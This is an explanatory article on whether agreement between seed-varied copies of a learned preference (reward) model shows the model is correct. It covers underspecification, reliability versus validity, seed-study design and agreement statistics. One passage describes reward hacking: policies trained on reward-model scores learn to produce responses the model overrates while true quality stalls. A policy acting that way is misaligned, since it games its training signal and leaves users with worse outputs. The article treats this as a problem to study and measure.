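# Does seed stability show that a learned preference model is correct?

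## What a preference model is, and how being consistent differs from being correct

A preference model is a machine-learning model that predicts which of two responses people would prefer. It learns from human comparisons to score each response, and preferred responses should score higher. Much of the literature calls it a reward model. Developers use these models mainly to tune chat assistants and other language models, where the scores are used in place of human judgments because people could never review every output. Training involves random choices, and a number called the random seed determines them. Developers can test how much a model's answers depend on those choices by retraining it with other seeds and comparing the copies. Seed stability is the degree to which the copies agree.

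Suppose a team trains five copies of a preference model that differ only in their seeds, and asks each to score two answers to the question "What does a $40 shirt cost after a 25% reduction?" One answer is "$30", which is correct. The other has a heading, three paragraphs and a bulleted calculation, and arrives at $35. All five copies score the long answer higher. Their agreement is evidence that this training procedure leads to the same verdict with almost any seed, and a sixth copy would probably repeat it, but the verdict is wrong. If five people had worked out the price separately, their agreement would be some evidence that they had the right price. The five copies learned from the same comparisons by the same method, so they could easily have all picked up the same mistake.

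Real preference models behave like this. Xie, Bai and colleagues (2025), in *When Distance Distracts*, trained a standard preference model with five seeds and tested the copies on RewardBench, a public set of response pairs in which one response is known to be better. The copies averaged 94.69% accuracy on ordinary chat pairs and 37.48% on harder chat pairs, where random guessing would give 50%. The average does not show how often all five failed on the same pair, but random errors would not push it that far below 50%, so something biased the copies towards the worse response.

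Style is one likely source of error. The test set *RM-Bench* (2024) isolates its effect by presenting the same content in different styles. According to *Patterning in Practice* (2026), a language model rewrites each response so that it has a short version, a detailed version in plain text, and a detailed version with formatting. The "Hard" part of the test pairs a right answer in a plainer style with a wrong answer in a more elaborate one. A leading model of 2024 scored 70.1% on the whole test and 46.6% on the Hard part.

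### How people's choices become scores

A preference model is trained on a large set of pairwise choices. For each one, an annotator reads a prompt and two responses and picks the better response. In *Lecture 2* of a course on learning from human feedback, Lambert gives the example of a prompt that asks for a one-sentence explanation of why the sky is blue. One response explains the scattering of short wavelengths, and the other says that light interacts with "the atmosphere and stuff". Some annotation schemes also record how much better the chosen response is, but developers usually keep only which response was chosen and which was rejected.

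The developer then takes a pretrained language model, which has already learned from general text to predict the next word, and adds a scoring layer. This layer reads the model's internal representation at the end of a response and turns it into a single number, r. A formula that Bradley and Terry published in 1952 converts two such scores into a probability:

p(A preferred to B) = sigmoid(r(A) − r(B)), where sigmoid(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

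If one copy gives the long shirt answer 1.8 and the short one 0.6, the difference is 1.2 and the formula returns 0.77, meaning the model predicts that people would choose the long answer 77% of the time. Scores of 101.8 and 100.6 would give the same prediction, because only the difference counts. Comparing raw scores from different copies therefore tells us little. Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, point out that adding any constant to all of a model's scores for a given prompt leaves its predictions unchanged. They therefore added a small term to the training objective that pulls the scores of each pair towards a sum of zero.

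Training adjusts the model's weights to make the annotators' choices more probable. The loss on each pair is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave the chosen response. With the scores above, the loss is 0.26 if the annotator chose the long answer and 1.46 if the annotator chose the short one, so the second case changes the weights much more. Developers usually make only one pass through the data, since further passes tend to fit the quirks of particular examples.

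Sun, Shen and Ton (2024), in *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling*, give one set of assumptions about people that leads to the formula. Each response has a fixed underlying value for its prompt. Each annotator perceives that value with a personal bias and picks the response that looks better. The difference between the biases on two responses follows a logistic distribution, which is a bell-like curve. Under these assumptions, disagreement between annotators is noise around a single true value. If 77% of people firmly prefer one response and 23% firmly prefer the other, the model can't represent the two groups and learns only a score difference of 1.2.

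Sun and colleagues also point out that preference data contains little evidence about any one response. When the same formula ranks chatbots on a public leaderboard, each chatbot has been compared many times. In the case they cite, 130 models shared 1.7 million comparisons. In preference data, a response is typically compared with only one other response, once. A single result can't determine its score, so the model has to infer the score from features that the response shares with others. The mistake about the shirt could arise this way. If longer responses won more often than they lost in the training comparisons, a model that rewards length will predict the annotators' choices better than one that ignores it.

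The training objective can make this problem worse. Xie and colleagues show that the size of each correction depends on how wrong the model's prediction was and how far apart the two responses are in its internal representation. Two solutions that are nearly identical except for one decisive error are close together, so they produce a weak correction even when the model ranks them in the wrong order.

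Reward models can also be biased against length. In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) tested five reward models on school mathematics problems, comparing wrong answers with concise and wordy versions of right ones. An older model favoured the wordy right answers but did no better than chance when the right and wrong answers were similar in length. Several newer models penalised wordiness so much that they preferred a concise wrong answer to a wordy right one. Fein and colleagues link this reversal to training data that developers had curated to remove the bias towards length. Retraining any of these models with a new seed would not change its training data.

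### What a seed changes

A language model is trained in at least two stages, each with its own seed. The seed for the last stage, fine-tuning on preferences, sets the starting weights of the new scoring layer and the order of the comparisons. It does not affect the weights inherited from pretraining, the comparisons themselves, the people who made them or the instructions those people followed.

The pretraining seed takes effect earlier than the fine-tuning seed. Eisenstein and colleagues pretrained their own language models to vary this seed, which in their runs controlled each model's initial weights and the sample of text it was trained on. Pretraining stopped before one full pass through the corpus, so models with different seeds were trained on different documents from the same corpus. Preference models built from different pretraining seeds differ more from one another than those that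 share a pretrained model, and they take far more computation to make. A team that starts from someone else's pretrained model can usually vary only the fine-tuning seed.

Copies can also match closely on held-out data, the labelled examples that developers keep for testing, but behave differently on other inputs. This is called underspecification.

### What the scores are for

A developer can use a preference model to steer a language model, which is called the policy. In best-of-n selection, the simplest method, the policy writes n responses to a prompt, the preference model scores them, and the user sees the highest-scoring one. The policy's weights don't change.

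Reinforcement learning changes the weights. The policy writes responses, the preference model scores them, and the algorithm makes high-scoring kinds of response more likely in future. Left alone, this process can carry the policy a long way from ordinary language, so developers subtract a penalty:

objective = average score − λ × KL(policy, starting model)

KL divergence measures how differently two models distribute their probability over possible responses. It is zero when they are identical, and it grows as the policy gives more probability to responses that the starting model would rarely have written. The number λ sets how heavily training penalises this divergence, so a higher λ keeps the policy closer to the starting model, while a lower λ allows it to change more to raise its score.

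Both methods move the policy's outputs away from the responses the preference model was trained on. For best-of-n, this drift is at most ln(n) − (n − 1)/n, or about 1.84 for 16 samples and 3.17 for 64. Reinforcement learning caused much more drift in the experiments of Eisenstein and colleagues. In their dialogue data, about 8% of responses were lists, with similar shares among chosen and rejected responses. After reinforcement learning against the averaged scores of five reward models, about half of the policy's answers were lists.

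The result is a distribution shift, a difference between the inputs a model trained on and those it receives later, driven here by the preference model's own scores. A policy trained to get high scores will learn to produce good responses, but also responses that the preference model overrates. When the score keeps rising while the true quality stalls or falls, researchers call this overoptimization or reward hacking. The KL penalty limits how far the policy can go in exploiting the preference model's errors, but it doesn't correct them.

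### Reliability and validity

Psychologists who design tests of intelligence and personality distinguish reliability from validity. A measurement is reliable if it gives the same result when repeated, and valid if it captures what it is meant to capture. *A validity-guided workflow for robust large language model research in psychology* (Lin, 2026) applies both ideas to language models. Under this approach, reliability requires stable results across repetitions and equivalent wordings, while validity requires several kinds of evidence that the scores reflect the intended quality. Seed stability is a kind of reliability in which the repetition is retraining.

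A measurement can be consistent without being correct. In *Reliability without Validity*, Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026) tested language models that judge which of two responses is better. Two of the judges had a test-retest reliability of at least 0.95 and a strong bias towards responses in a particular position. Each pair appeared in both orders, so an unbiased judge would have picked each position half the time, but the more biased of the two was off by 19 percentage points. Norman and colleagues note that a judge that always picked the response in position A would be perfectly repeatable. They reran the same prompted judges, whereas a seed study would train new copies. A preference model that scores each response separately cannot have a position bias, but it can favour longer responses just as consistently.

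Agreement between copies of a preference model that differ only by seed is weak evidence that the copies are correct. In *Convergent and Discriminant Validation by the Multitrait-Multimethod Matrix*, Campbell and Fiske (1959) define reliability as agreement between two attempts to measure the same trait by methods as similar as possible, and validity as agreement between attempts by methods as different as possible, with a continuum in between. Two fine-tuning seeds are very close to the "similar" end. Campbell and Fiske reanalysed data that included schoolchildren's ratings of one another for courtesy, honesty, poise and drive. The ratings had reliabilities between 0.74 and 0.89, but they correlated with a word-association test of the same traits at only 0.10 to 0.16. The word test's own poor reliability partly explains the low correlations. Even so, the ratings' consistency alone could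 not show whether they measured courtesy or general popularity.

Agreement with human labels may not be enough to show that a preference model is correct. *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests* (Cronbach and Meehl, 1955) introduced construct validity for cases in which no available measure fully defines the quality being tested. In one of its examples, a psychologist shows patients a figure made of dots, treats counting the dots as a sign of rigidity, and checks this sign against a psychiatrist's rating. But the psychiatrist rated an easy-going patient as rigid partly because the patient straightened a desk blotter. The rating is also an imperfect measure of rigidity, and may be no better than the dot-counting. An annotator's quick choice between two responses can likewise be an imperfect measure of which response is better.

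An instrument may come to deserve more trust than the standard that first justified it. Thermometers began as a stand-in for the feeling of heat, and people now trust them over their skin. They earned that trust partly because their readings were repeatable, but also because the readings fitted other facts, such as steady melting points and the pressure of gases. Cronbach and Meehl add that stability can count for or against a test, depending on what theory says about the quality being measured. For a preference model, the relevant fact is often how much people differ. If people split evenly on a question and five copies of the model trained with different seeds all give one side 95%, the copies agree with each other but are wrong about how people are divided.

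### Three meanings of "correct"

Whether a preference model is correct depends on what it is supposed to get right, and people who call one correct may have any of three targets in mind.

The most modest sense of "correct" is that the model predicts new labels from the same raters. The developer can measure this well by holding back some comparisons and counting how many the model gets right. The model succeeds by reproducing the raters' habits, good and bad. *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) reports that length systematically distorts human preference judgments. If the raters were in a hurry and tended to choose the long answer about the shirt, then all five copies are correct in this sense.

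Often the developer wants more than that. They want the considered judgment of the people concerned, which is what those people would prefer if they had enough time and information and had checked the arithmetic. Those people may be future users who have little in common with the paid annotators. For the shirt, that judgment is hardly in doubt. For most questions it is harder to pin down, and Lambert's *Lecture 8*, from the same course, gives several reasons. Preferences drift during and after labelling, they depend on how the interface frames the choice, and a choice does not always express a preference. When people disagree, someone must also decide whose preferences count and how to combine them. No set of labels fully defines this target, so it calls for construct validity in Cronbach and Meehl's sense.

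The remaining target, a practical one, is to guide a policy to outputs that people prefer, but training does not optimize for this directly. Lambert notes that a reward model learns to classify preferences, so its benchmark accuracy is "a proxy for a proxy". Accuracy is neither necessary nor sufficient for usefulness. For best-of-n selection, only the ranking matters, so a model whose probabilities are badly off may still pick the best response every time. In reinforcement learning, the size of the score differences also matters, because the algorithm weighs them against the KL penalty. A model that is right about 99 ordinary pairs in 100 can do serious damage if it greatly overrates one unusual kind of response, because a policy trained to maximize the score will learn to write that kind.

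## How to run a seed study and measure agreement

To run a seed study, a team trains several copies of a preference model that differ in one chosen respect, checks that they do equally well on held-out data, and compares their answers on inputs designed to expose differences. D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020) applied this method to image classifiers, medical models and language models in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*. An underspecified training procedure could return many models with about the same held-out accuracy, so an arbitrary choice, such as the seed, determines which one the team gets.

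### Why equally good fits can disagree

D'Amour and colleagues begin with a simple model of an epidemic. It divides a population of N people into susceptible (S), infected (I) and recovered, and the number of infected people changes at the rate

dI/dt = β(I/N)S − I/D

Here β measures how quickly the disease spreads and D is the average number of days a person stays infectious. Early in an epidemic almost everyone is susceptible, so S/N is close to 1 and the rate of change of I is roughly (β − 1/D) × I. Infections therefore grow exponentially at the rate β − 1/D, and we can learn almost nothing else about β or D from the early case counts.

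Suppose the counts show growth of 0.2 per day. A disease with β = 0.3 and D = 10 fits, because 0.3 − 1/10 = 0.2, but so does one with β = 1.2 and D = 1. About 30% of the population is infected at the peak with the first pair of values, compared with about 1.5% with the second. The second peak is lower because each infected person initially passes the disease to only 1.2 others instead of 3, and the epidemic runs out of people to infect much sooner. D'Amour and colleagues fitted such a model by gradient descent, the step-by-step method that also trains neural networks. The starting value of D determined which pair the fit produced, and pairs that matched the early data equally well predicted peaks that were orders of magnitude apart. Epidemiologists address this by using outside evidence, such as studies of how long patients carry the virus.

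Preference data can also fit several different models. If the longer answer in the training comparisons was usually also the more accurate one, a model can predict the annotators' choices by rewarding length, accuracy or some mixture of the two. Ordinary held-out comparisons have the same pattern, so they can't distinguish these models, but scoring a long, wrong answer, such as one about the price of a shirt, can reveal the difference.

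Some failures occur because the training data favour the wrong behaviour. D'Amour and colleagues call these structural failures and cite a classifier for skin lesions whose training photographs often showed surgical ink around lesions that doctors had already judged to be cancerous. The ink also predicted the diagnosis in the held-out photographs, so the most accurate model on those photographs had to use it, even though new patients would arrive without ink. Identically trained models share a structural failure, whereas they differ under underspecification because the data leave the behaviour open.

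Variation between seeds reveals underspecification, but not flaws in the preference data that every copy learns. If annotators preferred long answers, even wrong ones, rewarding length would raise held-out accuracy and every copy would learn to do it. If all the copies fail a stress test by a similar amount, the team should therefore examine the comparisons and the labelling instructions. If some copies pass and others fail, the training procedure can already produce a model with the right behaviour, and the team needs a further criterion for selecting it. Many tests show a mixture, with a low average score and a wide spread between copies.

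### Choosing what to vary

Varying the fine-tuning seed takes the least compute, since each copy needs only one fine-tuning run. *Risk-Aware Alignment Must Incorporate Reward Uncertainty* (Banerjee, Saha and Gopalan, 2024) reports that fine-tuning one reward model with two billion parameters took 51 hours on four graphics processors, so five copies would have taken about eleven days. Comparing the copies shows how much the model's answers depend on randomness in the last training stage.

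The team can also vary the data by training each copy on a bootstrap sample, which takes the same compute per copy as changing the seed. From N training comparisons, the team draws N at random, returning each one to the pool after drawing it. About 63% of the comparisons appear at least once, and some appear several times. The spread between copies then shows how much the answers depend on which comparisons the team happened to collect. If some prompts have several comparisons, the team should draw whole prompts, because otherwise nearly every sample will contain something about nearly every prompt and the copies will look too stable. A new sample also changes the order of the data, so the team should measure how much wider the bootstrap spread is than the spread from seeds alone. Bootstrapping can't reveal a habit that all the annotators share, because the habit will be in every sample.

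Varying the pretraining seed takes more compute than varying the fine-tuning seed, but it can reveal differences that no number of fine-tuning seeds would show. In *Pretraining Representation Lottery Determines Fine-tuning Generalization*, Yang and Park (2026) pretrained 278 small language models on statements about the geometry of 5,175 cities, such as the distance between two of them. The models differed only in their starting weights and data order. Yang and Park then fine-tuned each model to work out the angle between two lines joining pairs of cities. The four cities in each fine-tuning example were either all in the Americas or all outside them, while the final test mixed the two regions.

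The 278 pretraining losses all lay within 5% of one another, and the median model reached 89% on held-out examples of the kind it was fine-tuned on. But accuracy on the mixed test ranged from 7% to 50%. Yang and Park also fine-tuned seven of the pretrained models with fourteen seeds each. The fine-tuning seed mattered much less than the pretraining seed, except for models on the border between generalizing and not. These were tiny models on an artificial task, and the effect may be smaller in a full-sized preference model. But a team that varied only the fine-tuning seed of one pretrained model would most likely have found that its copies agreed, and would not have learned that a different pretraining run could change the result a lot.

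Few teams can pretrain a language model ten times, but some can use models that others have pretrained with different seeds. *PolyPythias* (2025) added 45 pretraining runs to a public family of models, which now has ten seeds at each of five sizes. Eisenstein and colleagues also released the models they pretrained for their study of reward models.

The team can also fine-tune a different base model, such as one from another developer. This takes no more compute than another fine-tuning run of the same size, and it may expose errors that come from one developer's pretraining data, though the copies still learn from the same human comparisons. However, the architecture, the pretraining text and often the size all change together, so the team can't attribute a difference to any one of them. The copies may also differ in held-out accuracy, which would mean they aren't equally good solutions to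 the same problem.

With enough computing power, a team can vary both the pretraining seed and the fine-tuning seed and separate their effects. D'Amour and colleagues pretrained the language model BERT five times and fine-tuned each version with 20 seeds, giving 100 models for each task. On one task, working out which person a pronoun refers to, all 100 models scored between 96.0% and 96.5%. D'Amour and colleagues then measured how closely each model's treatment of "he" and "she" followed the actual share of women in each profession. This correlation ranged from 0.26 to 0.51, and models with the same pretraining seed clustered together.

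### How many copies

Two or three copies are too few to measure a spread. *CRAX* (2026), a benchmark for reinforcement learning, ran 20 seeds on eight tasks. The 95% confidence interval was about ±90% of the mean score with two seeds, ±40% with three and ±22% with five. On most tasks, further seeds narrowed it little. Reinforcement learning is noisier than preference training, so the percentages will differ, but the first few extra seeds will still narrow the interval most because the samples are so small. If the scores are roughly normally distributed with a measured standard deviation s, the 95% interval around their mean is ±9.0s with two copies, ±2.5s with three, ±1.2s with five and ±0.7s with ten.

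With five copies, the true standard deviation could plausibly be anywhere from 0.6 to 2.9 times the measured one. Five copies are enough to notice a large problem, but a team that wants to report the size of the spread should train ten or more.

### Checking that the copies match on held-out data

The team next scores every copy on the same held-out comparisons to check whether any copy is worse overall. A worse copy will also do worse on stress tests, and that difference would not be evidence of underspecification.

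If two equally good copies disagree on a share d of n held-out comparisons, their measured accuracies will typically differ by about √(d/n) by chance. For example, two copies that disagree on 10% of 1,000 comparisons will often differ by about one percentage point. A copy that scores much further below the others has probably trained badly. The team should report it and analyse it separately, since failed runs are part of what the training procedure produces.

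A team should fix its list of seeds before training starts. *Performance Consistency of Learning Methods for Information Retrieval Tasks* (2025) suggests that some researchers may try one seed after another until the results look good. A team that does this, or replaces its weaker copies without reporting it, will make its training procedure look more stable than it is.

Every copy should also score the same stored responses. *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning* (2025) ran nine language models on mathematics tests 20 times each, changing only the seed that governs how a model samples its answers. The standard deviation of the scores was between 5 and 15 percentage points, and scores varied most on tests with only 30 or 40 questions. A preference model gives a fixed text essentially the same score every time, so this sampling noise enters a seed study only if a policy writes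 new responses for each copy.

### Stress tests

A stress test uses inputs designed to check a particular behaviour that the application needs. D'Amour and colleagues describe three kinds.

A stratified test divides ordinary test data into groups and compares performance across them. D'Amour and colleagues trained ten copies of a model that identifies skin conditions and grouped the photographs by skin type. In some groups, accuracy varied more between copies than it did overall. Small groups produce noisy figures, so they shuffled the skin-type labels to see how much variation chance alone would create. Chance could explain the result for one of the two groups that stood out (p = 0.29) but was a less likely explanation for the other (p = 0.03). For a preference model, useful grouping variables include topic, language, annotator and the difference in length between the two responses.

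A shifted test draws all its inputs from a different source than the training data. Ten copies of a model that detects eye disease, trained with different seeds, gave similar results on images from the four types of camera in the training data, but their accuracy varied more on a fifth type. Two of the copies had nearly identical calibration on the familiar cameras but clearly different calibration on the new one, so the same predicted probability matched a different actual frequency depending on the seed. For a preference model, the obvious shifted test uses responses from the policy it will score, including those that best-of-n selection or reinforcement learning has pushed towards high scores.

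A contrastive test changes one feature of an input and checks whether the output changes as it should. D'Amour and colleagues tested a model that predicts kidney injury from hospital records by shifting the recorded time of day, which reflects hospital routine more than the patient's health. Two copies of the model that differed only in their seeds both changed their predictions, but one was far more sensitive to the shift. The restyled pairs in *RM-Bench* are a contrastive test for preference models. A team can write its own test by lengthening the wrong answer about the shirt, adding a heading, or moving the error to a later line.

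The team needs a separate test for each behaviour it cares about, because a model's result on one of these tests is a poor guide to its results on the others. When D'Amour and colleagues ran their 100 BERT models through a set of language tests, performance on one test usually had little correlation with performance on another.

### Fifty image models and thirty more

D'Amour and colleagues' clearest numbers come from image classification. They trained 50 copies of ResNet-50, a standard image classifier, from scratch with different seeds. They also fine-tuned 30 copies of a larger model, BiT, from one pretrained version, varying the fine-tuning seed and the method of setting the starting weights. The held-out test was the standard one for ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. Some stress tests used corrupted versions of those photographs, and another, ObjectNet, used pictures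 of familiar objects in unusual positions and settings. The table gives the average accuracy, with the standard deviation across copies in brackets.

| Test | ResNet-50 (50 copies) | BiT (30 copies) |
|---|---|---|
| Held-out ImageNet | 75.9% (0.1) | 86.2% (0.1) |
| Pixelated images | 19.7% (2.4) | 55.5% (0.8) |
| Altered contrast | 9.1% (0.8) | 46.2% (1.9) |
| Motion blur | 10.0% (0.7) | 51.5% (0.8) |
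| Altered brightness | 60.7% (0.3) | 72.3% (0.2) |
| ObjectNet | 25.9% (0.2) | 52.0% (0.5) |

On pixelated images, the standard deviation in accuracy among the ResNet-50 copies was more than 20 times what it was on the held-out test. Average accuracy also fell by 56 percentage points. All the copies shared this weakness, and the drop was much larger than the differences between them, so a team that looked only at the spread would miss most of the problem.

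D'Amour and colleagues check three things before they attribute a spread to underspecification. First, the spread should be large compared with either the held-out spread or the differences between other known models. Second, held-out accuracy should not predict the spread well, since otherwise the copies were not equally good to begin with. In the corrupted-image tests, the correlations with held-out accuracy were weak and could have been zero. Third, the differences between copies should be systematic. To check this on ObjectNet, they compared the spread with the spread expected if errors fell at random among the copies. The ResNet-50 spread (p = 0.002) and the BiT spread were both too large for random errors to explain, but the spreads on the held-out test were not (p = 0.20 and 0.47).

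They also warn that changing the seed explores only some of the models that a training procedure could return. The learning rate, batch size, optimization method and way of setting the starting weights are often just as arbitrary, and D'Amour and colleagues conjecture that varying these in combination would reveal a far larger set of equally good models. Small studies can also miss rare outcomes. In Yang and Park's experiment, only 15 of the 278 pretrained models reached 30% on the mixed test, so a study with five pretraining seeds would have had about a three in four chance of missing them all.

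The spread between copies depends partly on how the team generated them. When D'Amour and colleagues changed the distribution from which they drew the starting value of D in the epidemic model, the distribution of predicted epidemics changed too. So if nine copies out of ten prefer the same response, that does not mean the response has a 90% chance of being the better one.

### Measuring agreement

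The simplest measure is the standard deviation of accuracy across copies. It shows how much the reported accuracy would change with another seed, but two copies can reach the same accuracy by getting different items right. In *Assessing the Macro and Micro Effects of Random Seeds*, Zhou, Savova and Wang (2025) therefore measured both the variation in fine-tuned language models' overall scores and the consistency of their individual predictions from run to run. They found substantial variation in both.

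Copies of an image model can have nearly the same accuracy but label many images differently. On ObjectNet, the accuracy of the ResNet-50 copies had a standard deviation of 0.2 percentage points, yet two copies disagreed on the labels of 51% of the images on average. On the held-out test, they disagreed on 16%. The BiT copies disagreed on 25% of ObjectNet and 6% of the held-out test.

Agreement for a preference model is the share of comparisons on which two copies pick the same response, averaged over all pairs of copies. Five copies give ten pairs. Since each comparison has only two possible answers, accuracy limits how much two copies can disagree. If both have the same accuracy a, and a is at least 50%, they disagree on at most 2(1 − a) of the comparisons. At 70% accuracy, disagreement can range from 0% to 60%, and it would be 2 × 0.7 × 0.3, or 42%, if the copies' errors were independent.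 Copies that guess at random agree half the time, so 60% agreement is only 10 percentage points above chance.

Some disagreements also matter more than others. If one copy gives a response a 51% chance of winning and another gives it 49%, they predict different winners, but their probabilities are close. If the figures are 90% and 10%, at least one copy is badly wrong about that pair. A team should report how often disagreements of each size occur.

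When a prompt has several responses, rank correlation measures whether two copies put them in the same order. Spearman's version, for n responses without ties, is

ρ = 1 − 6 Σd² / (n(n² − 1))

where d is the difference between a response's rank from one copy and its rank from the other. The value is 1 for identical orders and −1 for opposite ones. Suppose two copies rank five responses identically except that they swap the top two. The sum of squared differences is 2, and ρ is 1 − 12/120 = 0.9. Swapping the bottom two also gives 0.9. In best-of-n selection, however, the first swap changes the answer the user sees and the other does not. A team that plans to use its model this way should also count how often the copies choose the same top response.

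Rank correlation ignores how far apart the scores are, but reinforcement learning depends on those distances. For each pair of responses, the team also calculates the score gap, r(A) − r(B), with every copy and takes the variance of that gap across copies.

### Why raw scores must be centred

Comparing raw scores instead of gaps can be badly misleading. The Bradley–Terry formula's predictions depend only on differences between scores, so two copies can agree completely even if one adds a constant of several points to every score for a prompt.

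Taking the gap between two responses removes the constant. With more than two responses, the team can centre the scores by subtracting, for each copy and prompt, the average score of that prompt's responses. Every copy must score the same set of responses, or the averages will not be comparable. Subtracting one overall average per copy is not enough, because the constant can change with the prompt. For the same reason, the team should calculate rank correlations within each prompt and then average them. Eisenstein and colleagues point out that the constant also affects any method that takes the median or lowest score from several copies.

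Centring leaves differences of scale in place, as it should, because scale affects the model's predictions about people's preferences. If another copy doubled every score, the ranking would stay the same, but the gap between the shirt answers would grow from 1.2 to 2.4, and the predicted probability that a person prefers the higher-scoring answer would rise from 77% to 92%.

Banerjee and colleagues measured both kinds of variance in ten reward models trained on the same data with the same settings. The models gave widely different scores to the same correct answer about who created Superman. Banerjee and colleagues then ran the models on the four parts of RewardBench. The table shows the variance across the ten models in the score of the accepted (better) response, and in the gap between that score and the rejected response's. It gives the average and median of each variance over the pairs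 in each part. Scores lie on a scale from 1 to 20.

| Part of RewardBench | Score, average variance | Gap, average variance | Score, median variance | Gap, median variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chat | 4.22 | 2.37 | 3.81 | 1.38 |
| Harder chat | 4.95 | 0.80 | 4.53 | 0.24 |
| Safety | 5.56 | 1.56 | 5.14 | 0.85 |
| Reasoning | 4.71 | 0.09 | 4.44 | 0.01 |

A variance of 4 is a standard deviation of 2 points, so judging by the raw scores, the models seem to disagree considerably on every part. If a model's variations on the two responses were unrelated, the gap would have about twice the variance of a single score, but it has much less. On the reasoning pairs, nearly all the variation cancels out in the gap, because a model that scores the accepted response unusually high does the same for the rejected one. On ordinary chat, more than half of the average variance remains. A variance of 1.38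 is a standard deviation of about 1.2, so where the average gap is also 1.2, one model could easily predict 50% and another 92%.

The variance alone does not establish Banerjee and colleagues' conclusion that the models' preferences are much more consistent on reasoning. If the average gap on a pair were 0.05, a standard deviation of 0.1 would be enough for the models to disagree often about which response is better. Solutions that differ by one wrong step may well have small gaps, because they tend to have similar internal representations. To judge consistency, we also need the average gap or the share of models that choose each response.

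The ten models also differ less than ten full retrainings would. Banerjee and colleagues fine-tuned one model, attached nine more scoring layers to it, froze everything below them and trained the ten layers together for another seven hours, whereas ten full runs would have taken about 510 hours. The layers read the same internal representation and saw the same comparisons in the same order, so they can differ only in how they turn that representation into a score. Their agreement is therefore weak evidence of what a separate fine-tuning run would have learned, and some of their raw disagreement may be left over from the random starting weights. Even so, the variance differs greatly from pair to pair, and methods that give less weight to uncertain scores use that variation.

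### When one model seems to beat another

Teams often want to know whether a new preference model is better than an old one, for example after cleaning the data or changing the loss. If they compare one run of each, they can't separate the effect of the change from the effect of the seed. *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026) treats runs that differ only in their seeds as the control condition, because their spread shows what differences arise when nothing of interest has changed.

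The usual error bars on benchmark scores leave out variation from retraining, because they reflect only the limited number of test items or sampled outputs. In *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language*, the variation from retraining was roughly twice as large as the usual error bar. *The FID Lottery* (2026) trained an image generator with 25 seeds and found that retraining changed its quality score 3.2 times as much as drawing new images from a fixed model. Drawing more images made each trained model's score more precise, but reducing the uncertainty about the method required training more models.

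Sanchez, Macias Gordaliza and Bach Cuadra (2025), in *Accounting for Underspecification in Statistical Claims of Model Superiority*, add seed variation to the usual calculation. If SE is the standard error from the test set, and δ_A and δ_B are the standard deviations across seeds for methods A and B, then

total standard error = √(SE² + δ_A² + δ_B²)

A larger test set shrinks only the first term. If each method has a standard deviation of one percentage point, the total cannot fall below 1.4 points. To keep the chance of a false claim under 5%, the gap must be at least 2.3 points even with an unlimited test set. In simulations of medical imaging, Sanchez and colleagues found that gaps of more than about 3 points were needed in practice, and that a 1-point gap was unsafe at any test size. Their one-point standard deviation comes from studies with only a few hundred cases, and they expect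 less variation on larger datasets, so a team should measure the standard deviation of its own methods.

*Fairness Beyond a Single Run* (2026) uses a similar rule for speech recognition. Two single runs must differ by more than 2.77 standard deviations before the gap exceeds what seeds alone would usually produce. The 2.77 is 1.96, the usual multiplier for 95% confidence, times √2 because both runs vary. In one of the paper's comparisons between ethnic groups, the standard deviation across six runs was 0.108, so the smallest meaningful difference was 0.30. The paper warns that its figures are accurate only to an order of magnitude.

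Many published differences are smaller than these thresholds. *Performance Consistency of Learning Methods for Information Retrieval Tasks* cites papers that rank one language model above another on gaps of 0.008, 0.013 and 0.017 without reporting the effect of the seed. It concludes that such claims are not valid without that analysis. Whole rankings can also change with the seed. *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (2026) compared variants of a tool for interpreting neural networks on 34 measures. The same variant ranked first with all three training seeds on only nine of them.

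An effect can be statistically significant within a single run and still change sign with another seed, so a significant result from one run is not enough. *Why2Speak* (2026) trained policies on an accuracy reward with three seeds and measured how strongly each policy's behaviour depended on its reasoning. The effects were +0.046, −0.070 and +0.110, and each was statistically significant compared with that run's own controls.

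The remedy is to train several copies of each model with different seeds and compare the averages. Each model needs about 15.7 × (σ/Δ)² runs for an 80% chance of detecting a true difference Δ at the 5% significance level, where σ is the standard deviation across seeds. This formula reproduces the larger entries in the seed budget of *Fairness Beyond a Single Run*, including 94 runs per system for one comparison. If a preference model's accuracy has a standard deviation of half a percentage point across seeds, detecting a one-point improvement takes about four runs of each version, and a half-point improvement about sixteen.

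## What agreement between seeds can prove

If copies of a preference model trained with different seeds nearly always agree, the choice of seed has little effect on the model's answers, and randomness in training adds little to its error rate. But the copies could still share any number of errors. This is true of choices between two responses, of scores, and of policies trained on those scores.

### Two copies and two options

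Suppose two copies judge a set of comparisons, each with one right answer. If they pick different responses, exactly one of them is wrong. If they pick the same response, they are either both right or both wrong. Adding the two error rates therefore counts every disagreement once and every shared error twice, and halving the sum gives the average error:

average error = (disagreement rate) / 2 + share of comparisons on which both are wrong

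If the copies disagree on 6% of comparisons, the disagreements add 3 percentage points to their average error. If both copies are also wrong on 2% of comparisons, the average error is 5%. If both are wrong on 25%, it is 28%. The disagreement rate is 6% in both cases, so the team can tell them apart only by getting labels for some of the comparisons on which the copies agree.

When two copies of a model disagree, at least one is wrong, so their average error rate is at least half their disagreement rate. Agreement proves much less, since copies that disagree 6% of the time could have an average error rate anywhere from 3% to 97%. Two copies that never disagree could be right every time or wrong every time.

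With more than two copies, the same equation holds for averages over all pairs of copies, but counting the minority on each comparison gives a slightly better lower limit on the average error. Suppose five copies are unanimous on 80% of comparisons, split four to one on 15% and split three to two on 5%. At least one copy in five is wrong on each four-to-one split, and at least two in five are wrong on each three-to-two split, so the average error is at least 3% + 2% = 5%. It equals 5% only if the majority is always right.

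If two models are each less than 50% accurate, they must both be wrong on some of the same pairs. The five copies that Xie and colleagues trained averaged 37.48% accuracy on harder chat pairs, so any two copies were both wrong on an average of at least 25% of those pairs.

A team could estimate error from disagreement if it knew how the copies' errors were related. If two copies had the same error rate e and made their errors independently, they would both be wrong on a fraction e² of the comparisons. A disagreement rate of 6% would then imply an error rate of about 3.1%, assuming the copies did better than chance. But copies that learn from the same comparisons are unlikely to make independent errors.

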